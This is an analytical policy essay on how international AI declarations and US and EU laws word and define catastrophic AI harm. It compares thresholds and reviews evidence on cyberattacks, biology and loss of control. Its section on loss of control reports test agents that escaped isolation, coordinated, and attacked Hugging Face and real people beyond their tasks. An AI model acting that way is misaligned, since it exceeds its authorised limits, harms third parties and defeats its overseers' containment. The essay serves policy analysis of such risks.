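It is easier to guess why "catastrophic" survived. The word describes an outcome rather than a company's product, and the drafters had already hedged it with "potential for" and "even". Bloomberg had also reported, nearly two weeks before the summit, that Sunak wanted countries to accept it. Journalists would have noticed at once if a delegation had then forced the word out, but hardly anyone was counting how often the draft contained "dangerous".

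### The words available

Negotiators looking for a word for very bad outcomes have about five to choose from. Four of them form a rough scale.

"Existential" is the strongest term, used for a risk that threatens the survival of humanity or would permanently ruin its future. Scientists and company heads used the plainer word "extinction" in a one-sentence statement in May 2023, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reproduces. They wrote that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Scientists who sign such a sentence speak only for themselves, but a government that signed it would be asked why it still allows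 companies to build the technology. This is probably one reason the Bletchley text goes no further than "catastrophic".

"Catastrophic" can describe the end of civilisation, but California lawmakers have also applied it to an incident that seriously injures 51 people. Because the word covers such a wide range, governments with very different fears can sign the same statement.

"Severe" is a weaker word than "catastrophic", and the ministers in Seoul used it to mark the level at which action should be taken. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They also wrote about risk, which depends on both likelihood and size, where the Bletchley governments had written about harm, which depends only on size. An event that would kill millions but almost certainly won't happen is a potential catastrophic harm, yet an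 official could argue that it is not a severe risk.

"Serious" is weaker still. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident in which one person dies counts as a "serious incident". Replacing "catastrophic" with "serious" as a compromise therefore loses most of the meaning. The Bletchley wording is better than it looks because it contains both words.

"Systemic" does not belong on this scale. Financial regulators use it for a failure that spreads, as when one bank's collapse brings down others. In AI law it refers to how far a model's effects could reach, so a systemic risk need not involve deaths. Negotiators who know the word from finance and those who know it from the AI Act may accept it with different meanings in mind.

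### The harm words since Bletchley

The table gives the strongest wording in the main texts that governments negotiated. It leaves out the open calls of autumn 2026, whose first signatories did not have to persuade anyone reluctant. For New Delhi, it quotes the passage in the draft circulated by officials in Brussels that resembles Bletchley's sentence on understanding the risks.

| Date | Text | Harm word | Exact phrase |
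|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Catastrophic | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| 21 Mar 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Threats | "compound threats from malicious actors" |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Risks | "the broad range of risks" |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Severe | "severe risks" |
| 11 Feb 2025 | Paris statement | Risks | "the risks of AI to information integrity" |
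| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration (draft) | None in this passage | "the potential security aspects" |
| June 2026 | G7 leaders' statement, Evian | Risks | "emerging opportunities and potential risks" |
| Sept 2026 | G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement | Risks | "protecting our peoples from risks" |

None of the later phrases repeats "catastrophic", and after May 2024 none contains an adjective describing how severe the harm is. The change of hosts explains much of this.

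The two Seoul texts differ, even though they are dated only a day apart. The leaders' declaration, as China Daily (2024) reported, promised to address "the broad range of risks", which includes everything from biased hiring software to a pandemic. Its sentence on developers is also milder than Bletchley's, which gave a "particularly strong responsibility" to those whose systems are "potentially harmful". In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders at Seoul recognised only the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, without calling their systems potentially harmful.

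The ministers, who represented 27 countries instead of ten, used the stronger word the next day. They were discussing tests and thresholds and needed a term for the level at which a threshold would apply. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gave the building of biological and chemical weapons as the leading example. Officials who need a word for harm for a practical purpose may agree on one more easily than leaders who want it for a preamble.

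### Whether to define the word

No government at Bletchley had to say how many deaths make a catastrophe, and there are good reasons not to set a number. The British had two weeks to finish the text and could easily have spent all of it on a figure. Any figure also produces awkward comparisons. The United States and Rwanda both accepted the declaration, but a loss of $1 billion that a large American company could absorb would be a national disaster for Rwanda. A minister who defends a threshold of 1,000 deaths will also have to explain why 999 deaths are tolerable.

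An undefined word also stays useful as models change. Nobody in 2023 could list the ways the models of 2026 might do damage, and a definition based on the examples of the time could have excluded the incident that mattered. The declaration creates no legal duty, so no court will ever need to decide what the word covers.

Because the Bletchley Declaration does not define "catastrophic" harm, no one can say when a catastrophe has happened. Suppose an AI-assisted attack shuts down hospitals in one country and 40 patients die. That country's government could cite the declaration and call for a joint response, and another signatory could answer that it had meant something much worse. Both would be reading the text correctly. They would discover the disagreement during the emergency, when they had little time to settle it.

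Other people will also define catastrophic harm if the governments do not. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The governments had written of a potential for catastrophic harm, but had not written "to humanity". Readers could reasonably have thought that China and the United States had jointly warned of human extinction.

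Whether these drawbacks matter depends on how the word is used. A vague word causes few problems in a sentence that explains why governments are meeting. But if the word sets the condition under which a company must stop a release, or governments must consult within a day, somebody has to be able to tell whether that condition has been met. The ministers in Seoul recognised this and set themselves the task of defining the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no such definition.

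### Laws that count victims: California and New York

Legislators have to define "catastrophic" when a company's duties depend on the word. California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" by several conditions, all of which a case must meet.

The first step is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to harm. The harm has to reach a certain size: either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the damage and losses to property exceed $1 billion. It has to arise from a single incident. Finally, the model has to do one of these things in that incident:

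- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of training. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form and from lawful activity of the US federal government.

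California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When such a risk results in harm, the developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. For loss of control, the threshold for reporting is lower than the threshold for planning, and one death or bodily injury is enough.

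A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill gives the threshold as more than 100 people, while the Assembly's September 2025 analysis gives it as more than 50. Legislators explained their reasons in the findings at the beginning of the act, but did not explain why they chose 50.

New York followed a similar path. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, at first used the term "critical harm", which it defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. If a person used the model to do the harm, it counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could have prevented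 or reduced the harm.

This definition mattered because the same bill barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amendment brought some key definitions into line with California's, but other provisions still differ markedly.

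The current wording is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It no longer uses the term "critical harm", and it defines "catastrophic risk" with the same thresholds, the same three kinds of conduct and the same exclusions as California does.

The amendment halved the required number of victims and also changed which conduct and losses count. Under the first version, an AI model acting alone could cause critical harm through any conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The amended version lists particular crimes instead, but adds evasion of control, which need not resemble any crime. The first version also had no "single incident" rule. If a model working without supervision had defrauded a million people of $2,000 each over a year, the $2 billion total could have counted. Under the present wording, a developer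 could argue that this was a million small incidents.

### A law that looks at the model: the EU

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines "systemic risk" without specifying a number of victims. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of their actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Those effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products and services that other companies build on the model.

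The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the act's preamble, gives examples that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety. It also lists harm to democratic processes, which no American definition of catastrophe discussed here would cover unless people were hurt or property lost.

European officials decide which models fall under these rules by looking at what the models can do. The European Commission's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology advances, much as it does in Bletchley's definition of frontier AI. Under Article 51, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a model qualifies if technical evaluation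 shows such capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent ones. The act does contain one figure, which measures computing rather than harm. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, is more concrete. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that these providers must always assess:

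- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of control;
- offensive use in cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Providers also have to look for other systemic risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run, they estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, judge whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards if it is not. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), they also recognise that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art.

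The European approach identifies a dangerous model before anyone has to estimate a death toll. Its weakness is that the company makes the first judgement about what is acceptable, so two companies could honestly assess the same biological risk and set different limits.

### Two invented incidents

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the differences. In both, the model is large enough to be covered by all of these laws, the developer could have foreseen the risk, and the model's help was not available elsewhere.

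In the first case, three people use a frontier model to make a nerve agent. The model corrects their mistakes at the level of an expert chemist, and they release the agent in an underground station. Twelve people die and 58 are seriously injured. Closing and cleaning the station costs $300 million.

In the second scenario, a criminal gang uses a frontier model to attack companies that process card payments in Europe and the United States. Gang members choose each target and approve each step. Shops cannot take cards for four days and lose $3 billion in sales, but nobody dies.

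| Text | Nerve agent: 12 dead, 58 seriously injured, $300 million | Payments: no deaths, $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Unclear | Unclear |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Severe | Unclear |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic |
| New York, first version | Not critical harm | Not critical harm |
| New York, as amended | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic |
| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic | Systemic |

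The nerve agent attack has 70 victims, which meets the threshold in California's law and the amended New York law but falls 30 short of the one in New York's first version. The Seoul ministers set no threshold for victims and associated severe risk with a model that can meaningfully help non-state actors to acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. On their approach, the model would have posed a severe risk even if the attack had failed.

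In the payments case, the loss is three times the Californian threshold, but the attack falls outside the definition. Cyberattacks count only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the gang supervised the model. Nor did the model evade its user's control. On this reading, the developer would not have to report the attack to California as a critical safety incident. Under the European code, by contrast, offensive cyber capability is one of the four risks that a provider must always assess, regardless of who directs the model.

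If the gang had given the model a single instruction and left it alone for four days, the attack would meet California's condition about oversight. Lawyers could still dispute the financial loss, because the statute counts damage to, or loss of, tangible or intangible property, and sales that never took place may not be property. New York's first version referred to "rights in money or property", which may have been easier to apply to lost sales. Investigators would also have to establish how closely the gang had supervised the model, which the gang would have no reason to reveal.

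A drafter therefore can't copy the Californian definition unchanged into an international statement. Other governments would hardly accept the exemption for the US federal government, and many would want to include the payments attack. Legislators in both states also halved the number to 50 during bargaining, so negotiators from 28 countries would have little reason to treat it as more than an opening offer.

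The Seoul method is easier to borrow. Ministers used the word "severe" without a number and gave examples, so readers can tell roughly how grave a danger the governments had in mind. But governments tend to read a list of examples as the complete list. The Seoul paragraphs on severe risk cover chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight. A government that did not want to treat a $3 billion cyberattack as severe could point out that the ministers had not mentioned cyberattacks.

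## Naming the causes: cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control

Most statements on frontier AI also name a few fields in which the harm might occur. The Bletchley Declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology. Officials do this for a practical reason, which is that a foreign ministry has no obvious department to send a draft to if it refers only to "AI risk". A sentence about cyberattacks goes to the national cybersecurity agency, which already has technical staff, computer crime laws to work with and colleagues abroad it can call during an attack. A sentence about biological weapons goes to the defence and health ministries and to the officials who license exports of laboratory equipment. These people can tell the negotiators whether the sentence is accurate and act on it afterwards.

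Naming a danger also lets specialists test for it, which they cannot do for risk in general. For example, they can build a simulated company network and see whether a model breaks into it. The drawback is that departments that know the subject can object. A defence ministry that ignores a line about AI risk, for instance, will closely read one about offensive hacking.

### Why these two came first

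The British government chose the subject of the Bletchley summit before the negotiations began. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing for participants, officials said they would concentrate on misuse, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, and on loss of control. They left misinformation, bias and the automation of jobs to domestic policy and to international bodies, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, but said they did not mean to minimise those problems.

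One of the papers Britain published before the summit drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Using those assessments may have favoured dangers that security agencies already followed. In a speech on 26 October 2023, reported by Computer Weekly, Sunak spoke of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and cyberattacks, and described a complete loss of control as the most unlikely and extreme case.

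There are also good reasons to treat cyberattacks and biological attacks alike. In both, a few people can do harm far away, because a pathogen or malicious software can spread on its own. Lack of expertise stops many would-be attackers, and a language model can supply that expertise. By contrast, a terrorist who wants a nuclear bomb mainly lacks enriched uranium, which no model can provide. And no government will argue in public that terrorists should have cyber or biological weapons.

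The Bletchley Declaration mentions disinformation in the same sentence as cybersecurity and biotechnology, but as a risk that frontier AI "may amplify". ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* counted it as a third key area. Governments find it hard to agree on stronger wording because they disagree about what disinformation is, and some use the word for the opposition press. Bias appears in an earlier paragraph about AI in general, and the declaration does not mention job losses. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* noted that the summit's emphasis on long-term dangers caused controversy.

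Military use is probably the most important omission. Several of the governments at Bletchley were developing AI for their armed forces, and they discuss military AI elsewhere, for example at a series of summits that began in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration's wording on catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", is broad enough to cover a disaster caused by a state's own military AI, but readers are unlikely to think of that from the list of fields.

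### The list from Hiroshima to Seoul

The G7 published a longer list two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It belongs to the code of conduct of the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative named after the city where Japan hosted the group's leaders in 2023. Companies that follow this voluntary code undertake to consider seven kinds of risk when they test advanced AI systems:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making it easier to develop a weapon;
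- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software;
- risks to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- risks to individuals and communities, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting as much as a whole city or field of activity.

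The code does not rank these risks, so discrimination appears alongside nuclear weapons. The list could be this long partly because the G7 governments were telling companies what to look for and promised nothing about their own conduct. They still qualified one item, noting that offensive cyber capabilities could have "useful defensive applications" and might be appropriate to include in a system. An engineer who wants to repair a weakness has to find it first, just as an attacker does.

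The Bletchley statement, published by the UK government, names biotechnology as a concern but does not explain what a model would have to do in that field to cause concern. The term covers vaccines and crops as well as weapons. Loss of control differs from biotechnology and cybersecurity because it could happen in any field.

| Danger | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 |
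|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Offensive cyber capabilities | "Cybersecurity" | Not named |
| Biology and chemistry | Biological and chemical risks | "Biotechnology" | Help with biological or chemical weapons |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Loss of control | Self-replication, training other models | "Issues of control" | Evading human oversight |
| Disinformation | Named | As a risk that AI may amplify | Not named |
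| Bias | Named | In a general paragraph | Not named |
| Job losses | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Military use | Not named | Not named | Not named |

At Seoul, ministers moved from naming broad fields to naming specific abilities. Under their approach, testers measure what a model could do before accounting for safeguards. If the risk would be severe without them, the developer needs safeguards that bring it below that level.

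The first ability the AI Seoul Summit ministers named was to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons. This is much more exact than "biotechnology", because a scientist can design an experiment to measure assistance. But the ministers did not explain how much help is meaningful, and their wording does not cover help given to states.

The second cause the ministers name is a model's "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight. Capability and propensity require different tests. A model has the capability if it can get around a safeguard when asked, and the propensity if it tends to do so without being asked. Testers might find that a very capable model never tries to evade oversight, or that a model with little skill at it tries often. The ministers' examples include models that copy and adapt themselves without explicit human approval, so copying that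 researchers authorise in an experiment would not count.

The 27 countries that signed alongside the EU include the home countries of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not China. The ministers also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, "in accordance with each state's obligations". That qualification may be there for Israel, a signatory of the statement that has not joined the biological weapons treaty and has signed but not ratified the chemical one.

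The UK Government presented the Seoul statement as the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds. The promise was weak, since ministers said only that they "plan to collaborate", and countries agreed on none at Paris. This left developers, who had promised at Seoul to set their own thresholds, to decide what counted as severe.

Before the Seoul summit, the European think tank CFG proposed a simpler measure in its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, which was to treat every model trained with 10^25 or more computing operations as high-risk. CFG pointed out that the Bletchley governments had not agreed on how to tell high-risk systems from others. Regulators can check a figure for computing more easily than a judgement about weapons. But CFG expected the threshold to rise if models above it proved safe, and to fall as better algorithms let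 developers achieve more with less computing. Ministers who adopted it would have had to renegotiate it regularly, and it would not have measured what any model could do.

### The evidence on cyberattacks

Drafters in 2023 had little evidence to cite. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) recorded that the best models of the time made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. Drafters in December 2026 have much more evidence, especially on cyberattacks.

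Most of it comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, often before their release. AISI builds simulated computer networks and instructs a model to break in and take them over.

| Published | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | "The Last Ones": small and weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
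| May 2026 | "The Last Ones" | A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | "Cooling Tower": an industrial system | The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | "Zero Energy": stronger security, no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

"The Last Ones" is a test in which a model attacks a simulated network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But the model started with access to the network, and there were no defenders to notice the intrusion.

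AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The figures are uncertain at the top end, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models solved nearly all of them.

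The December result is the strongest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody at AISI had planted a route into the "Zero Energy" network, so the models had to find their own. The network took five months to design, build and secure. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in just over five hours. OpenAI had announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework.

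AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and again there was no human defence team. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British cyber defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

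Attackers already use AI. The Jakarta Post reported that AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It is hard to tell from such reports how much the AI contributed.

A drafter can therefore state with some confidence that frontier models can carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. The evidence does not settle whether such attacks could be catastrophic, because the models AISI tested took over a fictional company's network, which is far less than disabling a country's hospitals or power supply.

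### The evidence on biology

The largest controlled experiment on AI assistance in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found no clear benefit. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous questions turned off. Both groups worked without guidance for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

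Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

This null result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The group with AI also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

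Hong and colleagues caution that their figures are not an estimate of the worst case. The participants were novices, and they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. Better models have also appeared since, and experts may get more out of them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

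AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, reached a more worrying conclusion. It found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two findings are compatible, since AI could help a lot with writing a plan and much less with carrying it out by hand. A drafter who cites the "five times" figure should say that it refers to plans.

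Developers' own assessments are mixed too. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. But by its own assessment, the model had not crossed the threshold that the company had set for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Governments would have trouble applying the Seoul wording to these findings. If AI makes a laboratory task 1.4 times as likely to succeed, officials could reasonably disagree about whether that assistance is meaningful or negligible. The ministers' unfinished work on thresholds was supposed to settle such questions.

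### The evidence on loss of control

The best-known incident is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had meant to keep about 1,200 of them isolated from one another. They exchanged messages anyway, and about 700 joined an attack on the real company, according to METR, a non-profit research group that investigated the case. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

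The British government has had a similar failure. AISI acknowledges in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that during one of its cyber tests, agents acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools a human attacker would have. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. It described the incident as one of several across the sector.

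In both cases, people had set the agents to work on hacking and then failed to contain them. The agents exceeded their instructions, so officials now have much less reason than in 2023 to doubt that an AI system would act outside human direction. People could still stop the agents once they noticed, though. A catastrophic loss of control, in which nobody can stop the system, remains a prediction about more capable models. Transformer reported that AISI had found models quickly getting better at copying themselves, which would make them harder to stop.

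The Hugging Face attack was both a cyberattack and a failure of control. If a statement treats cyberattacks only as misuse, that part of the text may not cover an attack that no person intended. Drafters can avoid this by referring to cyberattacks "whether or not a person directs them".

### Whether the wording has kept pace

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, yet the Seoul statement, the most precise of the early texts, omits them. One possible reason is that the best models in 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to AISI, so the ministers had less reason to call the danger severe. For biology, the wording goes further than the evidence. That is defensible, because a government that waited for proof that AI could help someone start a pandemic might get it only after someone had used AI to start one.

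Smaller groups have since named cyberattacks too. The G7's digital ministers did so in May 2026 and its foreign ministers in November. The Paris call of the same month proposes early warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reported. The leaders' Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, mentions recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities.

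Texts negotiated with both the United States and China, such as the New Delhi draft and the G20's Carolina Principles, have moved the other way. Among such texts, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration still has the clearest wording on cyberattacks.

### What governments have at stake

Many of the governments that might sign a warning about AI-assisted hacking also carry out hacking operations. The United States has a Cyber Command and Britain a National Cyber Force, and American officials accuse China of secretly establishing access to American infrastructure, which China denies. Their agencies have an obvious use for a model that can break into a secure network on its own. If these governments signed a statement condemning "offensive cyber capabilities" outright, they would be condemning work their own agencies do.

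Drafters usually deal with this by naming the attacker, as in "malicious actors" or "non-state actors", which excludes attacks by states. They could name the target instead. In 2015 a UN group of experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through cyber operations that breach their obligations under international law. The norm is voluntary and states have accused one another of ignoring it, but it is agreed language. A sentence about AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, power and water could build on it without addressing espionage.

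Biological weapons are easier to name because states have already renounced them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans their development, production and stockpiling, so a party to it gives up nothing by warning that AI might help terrorists make them. This may be another reason the Seoul ministers named these weapons and not cyberattacks.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation that inspects sites. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention on biological weapons. Negotiators later spent years drafting a verification system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. Governments would probably hear the same objections if a statement on AI called for outside checks on biological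 laboratories. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. A drafter could quote that to American negotiators who resist any mention of verification.

Many developing countries have long complained that export controls on laboratory goods hold back their science. The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a weapon, but the Biological Weapons Convention promises these countries the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Safeguards on AI models could renew the complaint. If a developer makes its model refuse detailed questions about viruses and exempts only institutions it knows, a university in Boston will probably get access sooner than a public health laboratory in Kigali trying to identify an outbreak.

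The Bletchley governments welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, but did not connect this to biology. A health ministry that wants to protect its vaccine research should prefer the term "biological weapons", used at Seoul, to "biotechnology", used at Bletchley, because the narrower term does not cast suspicion on that research. It could also ask for a sentence committing governments to work with developers on access for legitimate laboratories in every region.

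## Why governments with different approaches to regulation want different words

Two governments can agree that a danger is real and still disagree over the wording of a statement, because people at home will quote it in arguments about the law. Campaigners for "binding safety standards" will remind parliament if a minister accepts that phrase in a summit text, and a company that opposes a new law can quote her if she accepts "industry-led voluntary measures". Each government looks for wording that fits the rules it has or the rules it wants. Stan made this point about the G20, which cannot create a regulator, although governments cite its agreed language when they act at home.

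Governments also bring their domestic vocabulary into international texts. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. Five months later the US-led resolution at the UN had almost the same phrase in its title. American officials could then present their domestic policy as something the whole General Assembly had accepted.

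The clearest example of non-binding wording ending up in a law is the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, revised the definition in November 2023, and EU lawmakers put a very similar one into the AI Act. Examples of a phrase about catastrophic harm helping or stopping a law are much harder to find. Officials guard against the possibility anyway, because they can easily ask for a different word during negotiations but can't withdraw the agreed one afterwards.

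### What the European Commission wanted at Bletchley

The British draft reached Brussels in October 2023, while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the AI Act. They did not reach a deal until December. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the Commission wanted the text to fit this law, including a focus on misuse in cyberattacks and on loss of control, and asked for a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety.

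The Commission had good reason to worry about being quoted. Less than three weeks after the summit, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. If the Bletchley text had recommended voluntary codes as the right approach to frontier AI, the three governments could have pointed out that the Commission had just accepted that approach.

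The final declaration includes wording that both London and Brussels could use. It recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and "pro-innovation" was the British government's label for its own policy. The next sentence says this approach could include "classifications and categorisations of risk". The AI Act classifies AI systems by risk in this way and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. The declaration also covers cybersecurity and control. The Commission therefore got a text compatible with its law, but Britain wanted to discuss those two dangers anyway, and it is not clear from the wording who proposed it.

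### What each government wants, and why

Until January 2025, the United States wanted texts that covered severe dangers without pushing everyday ones aside. In her London speech on the day of the Bletchley Declaration, Kamala Harris rejected what she called a false choice between protecting the public and advancing innovation. She also suggested that a harm can be existential for one person, such as an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Biden's executive order on AI dealt with both kinds of harm and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. American negotiators could accept the words "catastrophic" and "severe" in international texts because domestic policy already addressed such harms. But Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the negotiators had reason to avoid any promise that would need one.

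Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he took office. Three weeks later, at the summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he was "not here to talk about AI safety", as RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recounts. The Law Gazette quotes his warning against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". When a dominant company asks for safety rules, he said, a government should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. A large firm can pay for the lawyers and auditors such rules require, but a new competitor may not be able to.

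Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, was blunter at the New Delhi summit a year later. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to The Straits Times' *AI summit statement delayed a day to ‘maximise’ signatories*. But Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that he also called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity", and the administration says it is working with Congress on a national policy. It prefers domestic rules for particular sectors and uses. Its negotiators therefore welcome the words "innovation", "voluntary" and "national sovereignty" and resist both the phrase "global governance" and new institutions, as they did at the G20.

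The European Commission wants to defend its AI law and would like other governments to see it as a model. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the Paris summit that AI needs people's confidence and that safety is in the interest of business. She said companies would have one set of rules for 450 million people instead of 27 national ones. DW reported that Emmanuel Macron agreed about cutting red tape but argued that people would not trust AI without regulation. The words "trustworthy", "human-centric" and "governance" all suit the argument that regulation builds trust. The Commission has the most to lose from a sentence that presents binding rules as an obstacle to innovation.

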